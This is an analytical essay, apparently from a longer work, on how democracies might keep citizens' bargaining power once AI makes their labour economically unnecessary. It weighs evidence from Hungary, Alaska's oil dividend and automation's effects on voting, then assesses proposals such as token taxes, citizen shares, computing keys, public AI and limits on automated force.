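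Hungary is good evidence for re-equilibration under any of these definitions. Voters removed a government that had spent sixteen years entrenching itself. Orbán had written the electoral rules to favour the largest party, and they gave Tisza 71 percent of the seats for 55 percent of the vote. The recovery is incomplete, because that majority also lets Tisza change the constitution alone. *Hungary After Orbán* (de Kergolay, 2026) argues that the real measure of success is whether the new government builds a system that no leader can capture again.

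However, Orbán still depended on Hungary's citizens. He also depended on money from the European Union, which had frozen €16.4 billion of funds for the country.

V-Dem's newest report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Forty-four countries were becoming less democratic, including Italy and the United Kingdom, and only 18 were becoming more so. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in more than fifty years, mainly because power had shifted to the president. V-Dem's measure of how far Congress restrains him fell by a third in one year, but its measures of American elections stayed stable.

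Freedom House's *The Growing Shadow of Autocracy* (2026), which uses separate ratings, found that global freedom declined in 2025 for the twentieth year in a row. These findings do not overturn the narrow form of Boix's claim, since Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States still hold elections that governments can lose. But high income has not prevented a marked decline in the rights and legal limits that make such elections fair, and AI contributed little to that decline.

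### Pensioners have power without jobs

Retired people in every rich democracy look like a counter-example to the claim that people lose political power when their labour is no longer needed. About one in five Americans aged 65 or over works or is looking for work, yet about 75 percent of citizens in that age group voted in 2024, compared with about 48 percent of those aged 18 to 24. OECD governments spend about 8 percent of national income on public pensions on average, and Italy spends about twice that.

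Since 2011, British governments have normally raised the state pension each year by the highest of price inflation, wage growth or 2.5 percent, a policy known as the triple lock. From 2016 to 2020 they froze most benefits for people of working age. If governments looked after people in proportion to their economic usefulness, they would have favoured people of working age over pensioners. Older people's votes are the obvious explanation.

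Defenders of the dependence argument reply that pensioners depend on workers for any power beyond their votes. Workers back pensions because they expect to grow old too and would often have to support their own parents if the state did not. They also staff the courts that enforce pension rights and pay the taxes that fund pensions.

Greece shows how little those votes can achieve when a government depends on someone else's money. After 2010 its governments repeatedly cut pensions because the foreign creditors keeping the state solvent insisted on it. In January 2015 voters elected a party that promised to stop the cuts, and that July 61 percent of them rejected the creditors' latest terms in a referendum. About a week later the government accepted a deal that included further pension cuts. It had no good alternative, since leaving the euro might have left pensioners even poorer. Elections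 continued as normal, and the government left office after losing one in 2019. Democracy survived in Przeworski's sense, but voters had little influence over pension cuts. A government that lived on payments from a few AI companies could be in a similar position.

Pensioners show that a group can have political power without working, but their example does not refute the necessity claim, which is about countries where almost nobody's work matters.

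### Would voters stop accepting inequality?

*Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI* (frmsaul, November 2026) argues that AI could make voters more willing to tax the rich. In its account, voters tolerate inequality only because they believe it brings growth. Elites in the United States have strengthened that belief by giving ordinary people a stake in growth through retirement accounts and subsidised mortgages. Once AI does all the work and decides where to invest, rewarding owners will no longer make the economy grow faster, so voters will turn against inequality. The essay concludes that a country can have any two of inequality, democracy and superintelligence, but not all three.

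Suppose that low taxes on owners raise growth from 2 to 3 percent a year but cost the typical voter a tenth of her income. After twenty years she is about 62 percent richer than at the start, compared with 49 percent under higher taxes, so she is better off with low taxes. If growth is 3 percent either way, low taxes leave her a tenth poorer every year than she would otherwise be.

An older version of the idea comes from the American judge Louis Brandeis, whom Kenworthy (2026) quotes in *Capitalism, inequality, and democracy* as saying that a country can have democracy or great concentrated wealth, but not both. This has not held up as a statement of necessity, since the United States has had both for decades. frmsaul's version avoids the problem by adding a reason why voters put up with concentrated wealth.

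The argument also requires voters to weigh inequality against growth more carefully than many evidently do. In American surveys in the early 2000s, around two-thirds of people wanted to abolish the estate tax, which only about 2 percent of estates paid. The bargain might also continue after human investors are no longer needed. Even if low taxes no longer made the world economy grow faster, they could still lead owners to build their next data centre in one country instead of its neighbour. Voters in each country would then have a reason to keep taxes low, although voters everywhere would gain if all countries raised them.

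"Pick two" also leaves open which two a country will end up with. Voters might tax away the inequality, or owners might end the democracy. The essay gives good reasons to expect a confrontation, and the outcome would depend on whether voters could enforce a tax that owners refused to pay.

### What voters have done about automation so far

Industrial robots and office software give some idea of how voters respond when machines replace workers. Aina Gallego and Thomas Kurer reviewed the research in *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2022) and concluded that workers in routine jobs had lost most from recent technology and were disproportionately likely to support populist parties. A large group had gained from the technology and supported the status quo. Workers often blamed their losses on something other than technology.

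Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) found in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* that western Europeans whose jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for radical-right parties. Exposure raised support for the radical left much less. In the United States, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) estimated in *Political machinery* that Donald Trump would have lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in 2016 if the use of robots had not increased in the preceding years. That estimate assumes nothing else about those states would have changed, and the margins were tiny, so it is better evidence that robots shifted votes towards Trump than that he would have lost those states without them.

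These voters did punish the parties in power, as re-equilibration requires. But the parties they turned to mostly offered tighter borders, which do not slow automation, and some of those parties have little tolerance for courts or a free press. In *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang reported that telling Americans about the threat of automation did not change which policies they wanted. If voters misjudge the cause of their losses, elections can weaken democracy without reversing those losses.

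Acemoglu gives the longer history in his book *What Happened to Liberal Democracy?*, published in August 2026. He told the podcast Pitchfork Economics that American wages rose faster than productivity in the 35 years after the Second World War, and that less educated workers gained the most. Growing companies needed workers and had to pay them well, because unions and elected governments prevented employers from coercing or cheating them. Digital technology later let companies grow without hiring, and democratic politicians did not adapt. According to a summary of the book on IWB Blog, Acemoglu partly blames college graduates, who gained political influence while living further apart from everyone else.

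Boix's figures show how slow the response was. American labour productivity doubled between 1975 and 2016 while median earnings stayed flat, even though the country held eleven presidential elections in that period. Taxes and benefits softened the effect, so middle-income households did better than their pay suggests. In much of continental Europe, labour laws kept low wages rising and stopped earnings from becoming more unequal, but the private sector created few new jobs as a result. Democracies facing the same technology thus made different choices, which is evidence against a necessary outcome.

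The book also weakens the argument that the postwar decades prove elections can control AI. Acemoglu says elections spread prosperity then because companies needed workers. He thinks the end of democracy is a default outcome rather than a necessary one. In his view, democracy will not survive if AI goes on automating work and concentrating wealth, but engineers could develop AI that makes workers more useful, for example by helping electricians find faults in a complicated grid. He compares this with renewable energy, which cost more than ten times as much as fossil fuels in the early 2000s and now competes with them on price, because governments and researchers changed direction.

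### When the shock outruns the election

Manufacturing provided more than a fifth of European jobs in 1970 and less than a tenth by the mid-2010s. Voters had about eleven elections in which to respond. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years. If elections come every four years, there is a one in four chance that voters would have no election in that time, and otherwise they would have only one.

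Governments can act between elections. In March 2020, two weeks after the president declared a national emergency over covid-19, the US Congress agreed to send money to most households. Unemployment reached almost 15 percent that April. Yet the share of Americans in poverty, counting government help, fell from about 12 percent in 2019 to 9 percent in 2020. This is the best evidence that a democracy can support millions of people who have suddenly stopped working. But Congress expected the unemployed to go back to work, and it let most of the payments lapse. By 2022 the poverty rate was back above 12 percent.

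Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, expects the AI boom to hold down wages rather than cause mass unemployment. This slower shock has its own danger, because voters notice a closed factory more easily than a pay rise that would have been larger without AI.

### When money captures the politicians

Re-equilibration also fails if politicians fear losing donors more than losing voters. According to Boix, the richest 0.01 percent of American households gave between 10 and 15 percent of all campaign contributions in federal elections until the early 1990s, and 40 percent by 2012. Their donations once roughly matched those of trade unions but were four times as large by 2012.

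AI companies and their investors have since become large donors. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation in the 2026 elections. By February 2026 Meta had set aside about $65 million, mostly for state races, and Anthropic had given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI rules. These sums total a little over 1 percent of the roughly $16 billion spent on the 2024 federal elections. The money can still matter a great deal in a party primary, where few people vote and a few million dollars buy most of the advertising.

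The companies disagree with one another, which gives candidates some freedom. A candidate who loses one company's support may win another's. That freedom would disappear on a question where the companies' interests coincide, such as a heavy tax on computing.

Automation would also make political influence cheaper relative to what is at stake. The 2024 American elections cost about 0.05 percent of national income. In the imaginary country whose income has grown to 1,500, spending ten times that share would cost owners about 8, while a 33 percent tax would cost them 495.

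Acemoglu replies that wealth does not have to become power. He says that Sweden had many billionaires in the 2000s but none of them noticeably damaged its politics, because its institutions kept them from using their money to gain political power. But Sweden abolished its inheritance tax in 2004 and its wealth tax in 2007, partly because of worries that rich people were moving their money abroad. Strict rules on donations cannot prevent that kind of influence, because an owner can threaten to leave without giving a politician anything.

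### When voters cannot see the harm

Orbán lost the election despite his control of information. Fidesz used AI in its campaign, but D-Hub judges that this failed to persuade people. Magyar visited more than 700 towns and villages, and some 2,500 local groups carried his campaign to places where most news came from pro-government media. Hungarians could also check what they heard against their own wages and hospitals.

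That check works for harms people can feel. It would work less well in the mild outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, where people grow richer while their decisions matter less. Goldstein and Salib's argument requires only that voters notice when things are going badly, but in this case things would seem to be going well, so the government would lose no votes by letting citizens' power decline.

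Boix notes that the Chinese state monitors social media to learn what people want and adjusts its policies in response. AI could give a democratic government better tools for this, letting it find and fix every grievance that might make it lose an election while leaving in place any change that weakened voters' control over it. Its citizens would get much of what they wanted, but they wouldn't know whether they could still vote it out until they tried.

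## What could replace the bargaining power that work gives citizens?

Several writers want to give citizens a new source of power before their work stops providing one, because citizens who wait for an election to test their power may learn too late that they have lost it. This is difficult because, as Hadshar pointed out, almost anything the state might give people in place of wages is easier to take away than their ability to work.

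One way to judge a proposal is to ask what citizens would still have a year after a hostile government took office. If the proposal gives them only an income, the government can stop paying it. A better proposal would leave them with something they own, or something the government needs and they can refuse to supply.

### Basic income and the Alaskan dividend

A universal basic income is a regular payment from the state to every citizen, whether or not they work. According to Dorrell, in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton have endorsed the idea. It would meet the most urgent need, since people who lost their wages could still pay the rent. But Carvalho (2025) argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that an elite that no longer depended on workers would have no incentive to support the payments.

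Alaska has tested how politically safe a universal payment is. The state saves part of its oil revenue in an investment fund, and since 1982 it has paid almost every resident an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. In 1999 politicians asked voters to let them spend some of those earnings on the state budget, and promised everyone a dividend of at least $1,700 that year and the next. Even so, 83 percent voted no, according to Ballotpedia's *Alaska 1999 ballot measures*.

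Then oil prices fell, and Alaska had no state income tax or sales tax to replace the lost revenue. In May 2016 the legislature set aside about $1.36 billion for dividends under a formula in state law. The next month Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, according to the court opinion on FindLaw, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,000. A state senator and two former legislators sued and lost. The Alaska Supreme Court ruled that the dividend "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs", as quoted in the Anchorage Daily News article *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker’s 2016 veto* (2017).

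Voters also tried to reverse the cut. Several legislators who had supported spending the fund's earnings lost their seats, and in 2018 Mike Dunleavy became governor after promising to restore the old formula (Anchorage Daily News' *Timeline* (2019)). The legislature still refused to pay that much. It set the 2026 dividend at $1,000, plus $200 for energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since.

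Supporters of basic income can reply that the payment has lasted for more than forty years, and that the cuts funded public services rather than enriching officials. The loss still fell hardest on people with no other income from capital. The 2016 veto cost a family of four about $3,900, whatever its income. Nationally, the richest fifth of households average about $10,200 a year from investments and the middle fifth about $1,300, according to *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response* (Keithley, 2026).

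Alaska's constitution forbids the state to spend the fund's principal, and no governor has done so, but only an ordinary law provides for the dividend. A constitutional guarantee would therefore make a basic income safer, as long as courts could still enforce it. Dunleavy proposed such a guarantee for the dividend, but the legislature did not put it to the voters. The Marshall Islands began paying every resident citizen about $200 a quarter in late 2025. No large country has a permanent basic income that people could live on.

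### Where the money would come from

Taxes on wages could not pay for a basic income once wages were a small part of national income. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) show this with a formula that Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, reproduce:

*T* = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*))

where *T* is the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income, *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks as the tax rises. If *ε* is 0.5 and workers receive 60 percent of income, the limit is 46 percent of national income. If they receive 5 percent, it is just under 5 percent.

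Korinek and Lockwood would first shift taxes towards consumption, while people are still the main consumers. They would tax the AI systems' own capital later, if those systems came to use most resources. A consumption tax could keep the state solvent, but people who paid it out of a state income would gain no bargaining power, because the government could pay them less.

Irwin and colleagues suggest a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models process, and AI companies usually charge by the token. The tax would be a percentage of those sales. Data-centre operators would check the companies' token counts. If they couldn't, they would apply a standard charge for that type of model, and if that failed, auditors would inspect the system itself. The government of the country where people use the AI would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies would also receive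 revenue.

The tax would exempt AI that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. A law firm that replaced its clerks with AI would therefore pay no tax on it, but a student who asked a chatbot for help with an essay would. Firms and individuals could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues leave for future research.

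They also consider the objection that countries with leading AI companies could block the tax. Similar pressure worked in June 2025, when Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies the day before the first payments were due because President Trump had broken off trade talks over it. Britain kept a comparable tax when it made a trade deal with the United States that year, so such pressure does not always succeed. For now the token tax is a research proposal rather than a bill.

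A tax on all income from capital would reach the law firm's savings, but it might shrink the economy. Dorrell describes a study in which Emma Rockall and two colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) modelled a 15 percent tax in Britain to fund a basic income. In their simulation, AI raises output by 21 percent and the tax then lowers it by 27 percent, leaving the economy about 12 percent smaller than before AI. Average wages also fall by 12 percent. The poorest households still end up better off, but total household income falls by more than twice what the tax raises.

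The estimate seems high. Under the textbook formula in which capital earns 40 percent of income, a tax that made capital 15 percent more expensive would lower output by about 9 percent in the long run. Much of the difference probably comes from assumptions about how readily firms would give up AI if machines cost more, which nobody has measured well. In 2024 other IMF staff recommended higher taxes on capital income but advised against a special tax on robots or AI (The National, 2024). Dorrell also cites Acemoglu's estimate that American taxes add about 25 percent to the cost of employing people but only 5 percent to the cost of software and equipment. A moderate rise in capital taxes might therefore mainly remove an existing reason to automate.

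None of these taxes would give citizens anything to withhold. But Myerson would use a tax on AI to subsidise education, since he expects AI to weaken people's own reasons to study. Governments can't confiscate what people know. Educated people could also check AI systems' advice and run a ministry without AI if necessary, though only if the ministry still employed some of them.

### Who would vote citizens' shares?

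Boix has discussed giving citizens capital instead of income, an idea known as universal basic capital. Everyone would own a share of the economy's machines and companies, so their income would rise with profits as wages fell.

Britain tried a small version of this. From 2005, the government gave each child born since September 2002 at least £250 to invest until they turned 18. A new government ended the scheme for babies born from January 2011, but about six million children kept their accounts because these were their legal property. By contrast, Walker could halve Alaska's dividend with a single veto.

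Property can still be taken. In late 2010 Viktor Orbán's government told about three million Hungarians to move their private pension savings to the state or lose future rights to a state pension, and almost all of them complied. People can also lose shares by selling them. In the early 1990s Russia gave its citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many who needed cash sold their vouchers cheaply, and a small group ended up with much of the country's industry. A ban on selling would prevent this, but people would then need a fund to hold the shares for them, and somebody would have to control the fund.

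In 2025 the United States enacted a scheme that puts $1,000 of government money into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. That is far too little to replace wages. At a 4 percent return, it takes a $500,000 portfolio to pay someone $20,000 a year. Giving one to each of roughly 270 million American adults would take $135 trillion, most of the wealth that American households own today. The country could afford this only if AI made it much richer.

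To build up larger holdings, Sam Altman proposed in a 2021 essay that big companies give a public fund shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year. The fund would distribute money and shares to all adults. After ten years, the public would have received about 22 percent of each company.

Shares can carry votes as well as a right to profits, and the votes might give citizens power over AI companies. But under most existing arrangements, someone else casts them. The managers of an investment fund usually vote the shares it holds. In American employee ownership plans at private companies, a trustee votes on most matters, and workers vote only on major events such as a merger. When the US government took about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in 2025, it agreed to vote with the company's board on most questions. At Anthropic, the founders could outvote citizens on most matters even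 if citizens owned almost the whole company.

A law could require AI companies to give citizens' shares full voting rights and let each citizen vote directly or choose a representative. If ministers cast the votes instead, the governing party would gain control of the AI companies, and citizens would have no more power than elections already give them.

Paolo Natali's New Republic article *Who Should Own the Robots?* proposes giving shares specifically to displaced workers. It also points out that AI can eliminate office jobs before the people in them start to see themselves as a group, which makes it hard for them to unionize. The same problem would make it hard for them to win the shares. Giving shares to everyone would create a larger group with a reason to defend the scheme.

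### Keys to the computers

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose the closest substitute for the strike. They warn that a government that distributes wealth could later withhold it. They would therefore also give each citizen a unique digital key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could switch on or lease to somebody else. If citizens refused to do either, that computing power would stand idle.

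In the imaginary country whose income has grown to 1,500, computing produces 1,425 of it. If citizens' keys covered half the computing and four in five citizens withheld them, output would fall by 570, or 38 percent. A strike by four in five workers would reduce output by 4 percent.

A key would be weaker than labour in some ways. People short of money might lease their keys for ten years and have nothing left to withhold, though the law could limit leases to a month. One person withholding a key would also achieve nothing, so key holders would need something like a union.

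A harder problem is that someone has to make the locks and guard the buildings, and a government that controlled those people could replace the locked chips or force the manufacturer to override the locks. It could also build new data centres without locks, or use better software to get more from the chips that citizens did not control. If software doubled what each chip could do, the unlocked half of the country's chips would do as much as all of them had before.

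Defenders could reply that replacing millions of chips takes time and requires the cooperation of chip manufacturers, some of them abroad. Citizens would therefore have warning and a chance to respond while their keys still mattered. That is better than a payment that can stop overnight, but nobody has tested the scheme, even in one data centre, and no legislature has adopted it. Legislators have at least considered rules built into hardware, since a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025 would require exported AI chips to include location verification.

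### Public AI and antitrust

A government could also own AI systems, or the computers that run them, so that courts, schools and citizens would not have to rely on a few companies. Carvalho makes a similar case for countries outside the United States. He warns that companies controlling a large part of the world's "cognitive labor force" could cut a country off, which would be the equivalent of a national strike. AI companies would then be able to put pressure on governments by withholding labour, as workers once could.

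Several governments have begun to build public AI systems. In September 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, an open-weight model trained on a public supercomputer. The same month, California passed a law to plan a public computing cluster. Such projects have far less money than the leading AI companies, but a public agency can be useful without training the best model, because it can run open-weight models that are only a few months behind.

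Public ownership of AI helps citizens only if they control the public body that runs it. A minister who could shut off a judge's AI system would have the same power over the judge as a company that owned it. An independent board, like those that run public broadcasters in some countries, could run the service under a law that guaranteed access for courts, opposition parties and local councils. This would make the help citizens get from AI harder to take away, but it would not give them anything to withhold, as workers can withhold their labour.

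Carvalho wants antitrust law to limit economic power as well as high prices, as its American founders intended in 1890. Market shares can fail to reveal this power. In his example, an investor buys 51 percent of a company worth $100 billion. That company buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $10 billion each, and each of those buys 51 percent of ten companies worth $1 billion each. The investor now controls companies worth $300 billion but has a right to only about 30 percent of their profits. If the companies are in different industries, none of those industries may look concentrated. Carvalho wants regulators to map such chains of control before approving a merger.

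He accepts that breaking up successful companies could slow innovation, and would aim the law at companies that block competitors rather than at all successful ones. He expects lobbying to be the larger obstacle. American courts have also been cautious. In September 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search declined to make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with it.

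Competition among AI companies makes it harder for their owners to act together and lets a citizen who dislikes one company's AI use another's, but it does not make owners need citizens. Carvalho says that even if AI became cheap and many firms could build it, the main danger would still be that classes would no longer depend on each other.

### Strengthening local government

Myerson argues that AI could concentrate power enough to undermine political institutions unless countries strengthen the local foundations of those institutions. Local government matters, according to his earlier work on federalism, because a mayor with a real budget can show voters that she governs well and so become a credible candidate for national office. National leaders then face rivals they did not appoint.

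Local office can give politicians a base from which to build an alternative government, but it can't protect them from courts and police that the national government controls. Turkey is an example of both. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan became known nationally as mayor of Istanbul. In 2019 Ekrem İmamoğlu won the same office from Erdoğan's party and became his strongest rival. In March 2025 the authorities jailed İmamoğlu just as his party was choosing him as its presidential candidate.

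Local governments can also bargain with AI companies, because they can often refuse permission to build a data centre. *AI Needs a Grange* (Lehrer and de Quesada Covey, 2026) takes as its model the American farmers' movement of the 1870s. The farmers persuaded several states to limit what railways and grain warehouses could charge, and the Supreme Court upheld such a law in 1877. A town could likewise demand a share of revenue, or free computing for its schools, before approving a data centre.

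A company can go to another town, and towns that need money often compete to offer it tax breaks. Common terms across a state or country would prevent this, but they require the central government's support. In the United States, President Trump instead ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws that his administration considers too burdensome.

### Protecting elections from money and machines

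Limits on campaign money would keep owners from buying influence over the government that taxes them. France has banned companies from giving to parties and candidates since 1995. Limits are harder to pass and keep in the United States, where courts treat much political spending as protected speech. In 2024 about three-quarters of Maine voters approved a $5,000 limit on donations to groups that campaign independently of candidates, but a federal judge blocked it the following year.

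Carvalho would go further and choose some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose many officials. Someone who never ran for office owes nothing to donors. Critics usually object that such people would lack expertise, and Carvalho replies that AI will make human expertise less important in government. But a newcomer who relies on an AI system may depend heavily on whoever built it. Ireland has tried a safer version, in which citizens chosen at random advise parliament. One of these assemblies recommended changing the ban on abortion, and voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum.

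Legal limits on automated force would preserve the power of soldiers and police to refuse an order. Parliament could require a human officer to decide on every use of force inside the country, and could limit how many armed machines the police and army may own. The limit on numbers would probably be more effective, because a president who intends to cancel an election will ignore a rule about human officers but can't quickly acquire an army of robots. These limits would work alongside AI systems trained to refuse to help with a coup.

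Generals may object that an enemy without such limits would win a war. Applying the limits only at home would partly answer this objection, but an army could turn weapons built for a foreign war on its own citizens. Existing rules are weak. A 2012 Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but the department can rewrite it. No global treaty bans autonomous weapons. Public opposition has sometimes been effective. In 2022 San Francisco's board of supervisors voted to let police kill with remote-controlled robots, then reversed the decision a week later after protests.

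### What has to come first

Irwin and colleagues want legislatures to tax AI before governments lose their incentive to look after citizens. But a later legislature can repeal an early tax, so acting early helps most when it creates something hard to undo.

| Measure | Can it wait until work is secondary? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates and the size of a basic income | Yes, if elections still decide policy | A parliament can change them in any budget |
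| A constitutional guarantee of income | No | Owners have more reason to agree while they still need workers |
| Citizens' shares with full votes | No | Stakes cost less before profits arrive, and founders may already have fixed the voting rules |
| Keys to computing | No | Manufacturers must install the locks before data centres fill up with unlocked chips |
| Public AI | Partly | Open-weight models make it easy to start now, but companies may stop publishing them |
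| Antitrust | Partly | Courts can act later, but by then the companies may have more influence over them |
| Local terms for data centres | No | A town has most to bargain with before construction |
| Limits on automated force | No | They protect citizens only while people still do the policing |

Some workers have already used their bargaining power to win written limits on AI and automation. Dorrell reports that Hollywood writers won limits on the use of AI in scripts after a strike of nearly five months in 2023. American dockworkers went on strike in 2024 and won protection against fully automated equipment, though not the total ban on automation they had demanded. Both groups succeeded because employers still needed them. The dockworkers' contract expires in 2030, when they will have to bargain again, possibly with less power.
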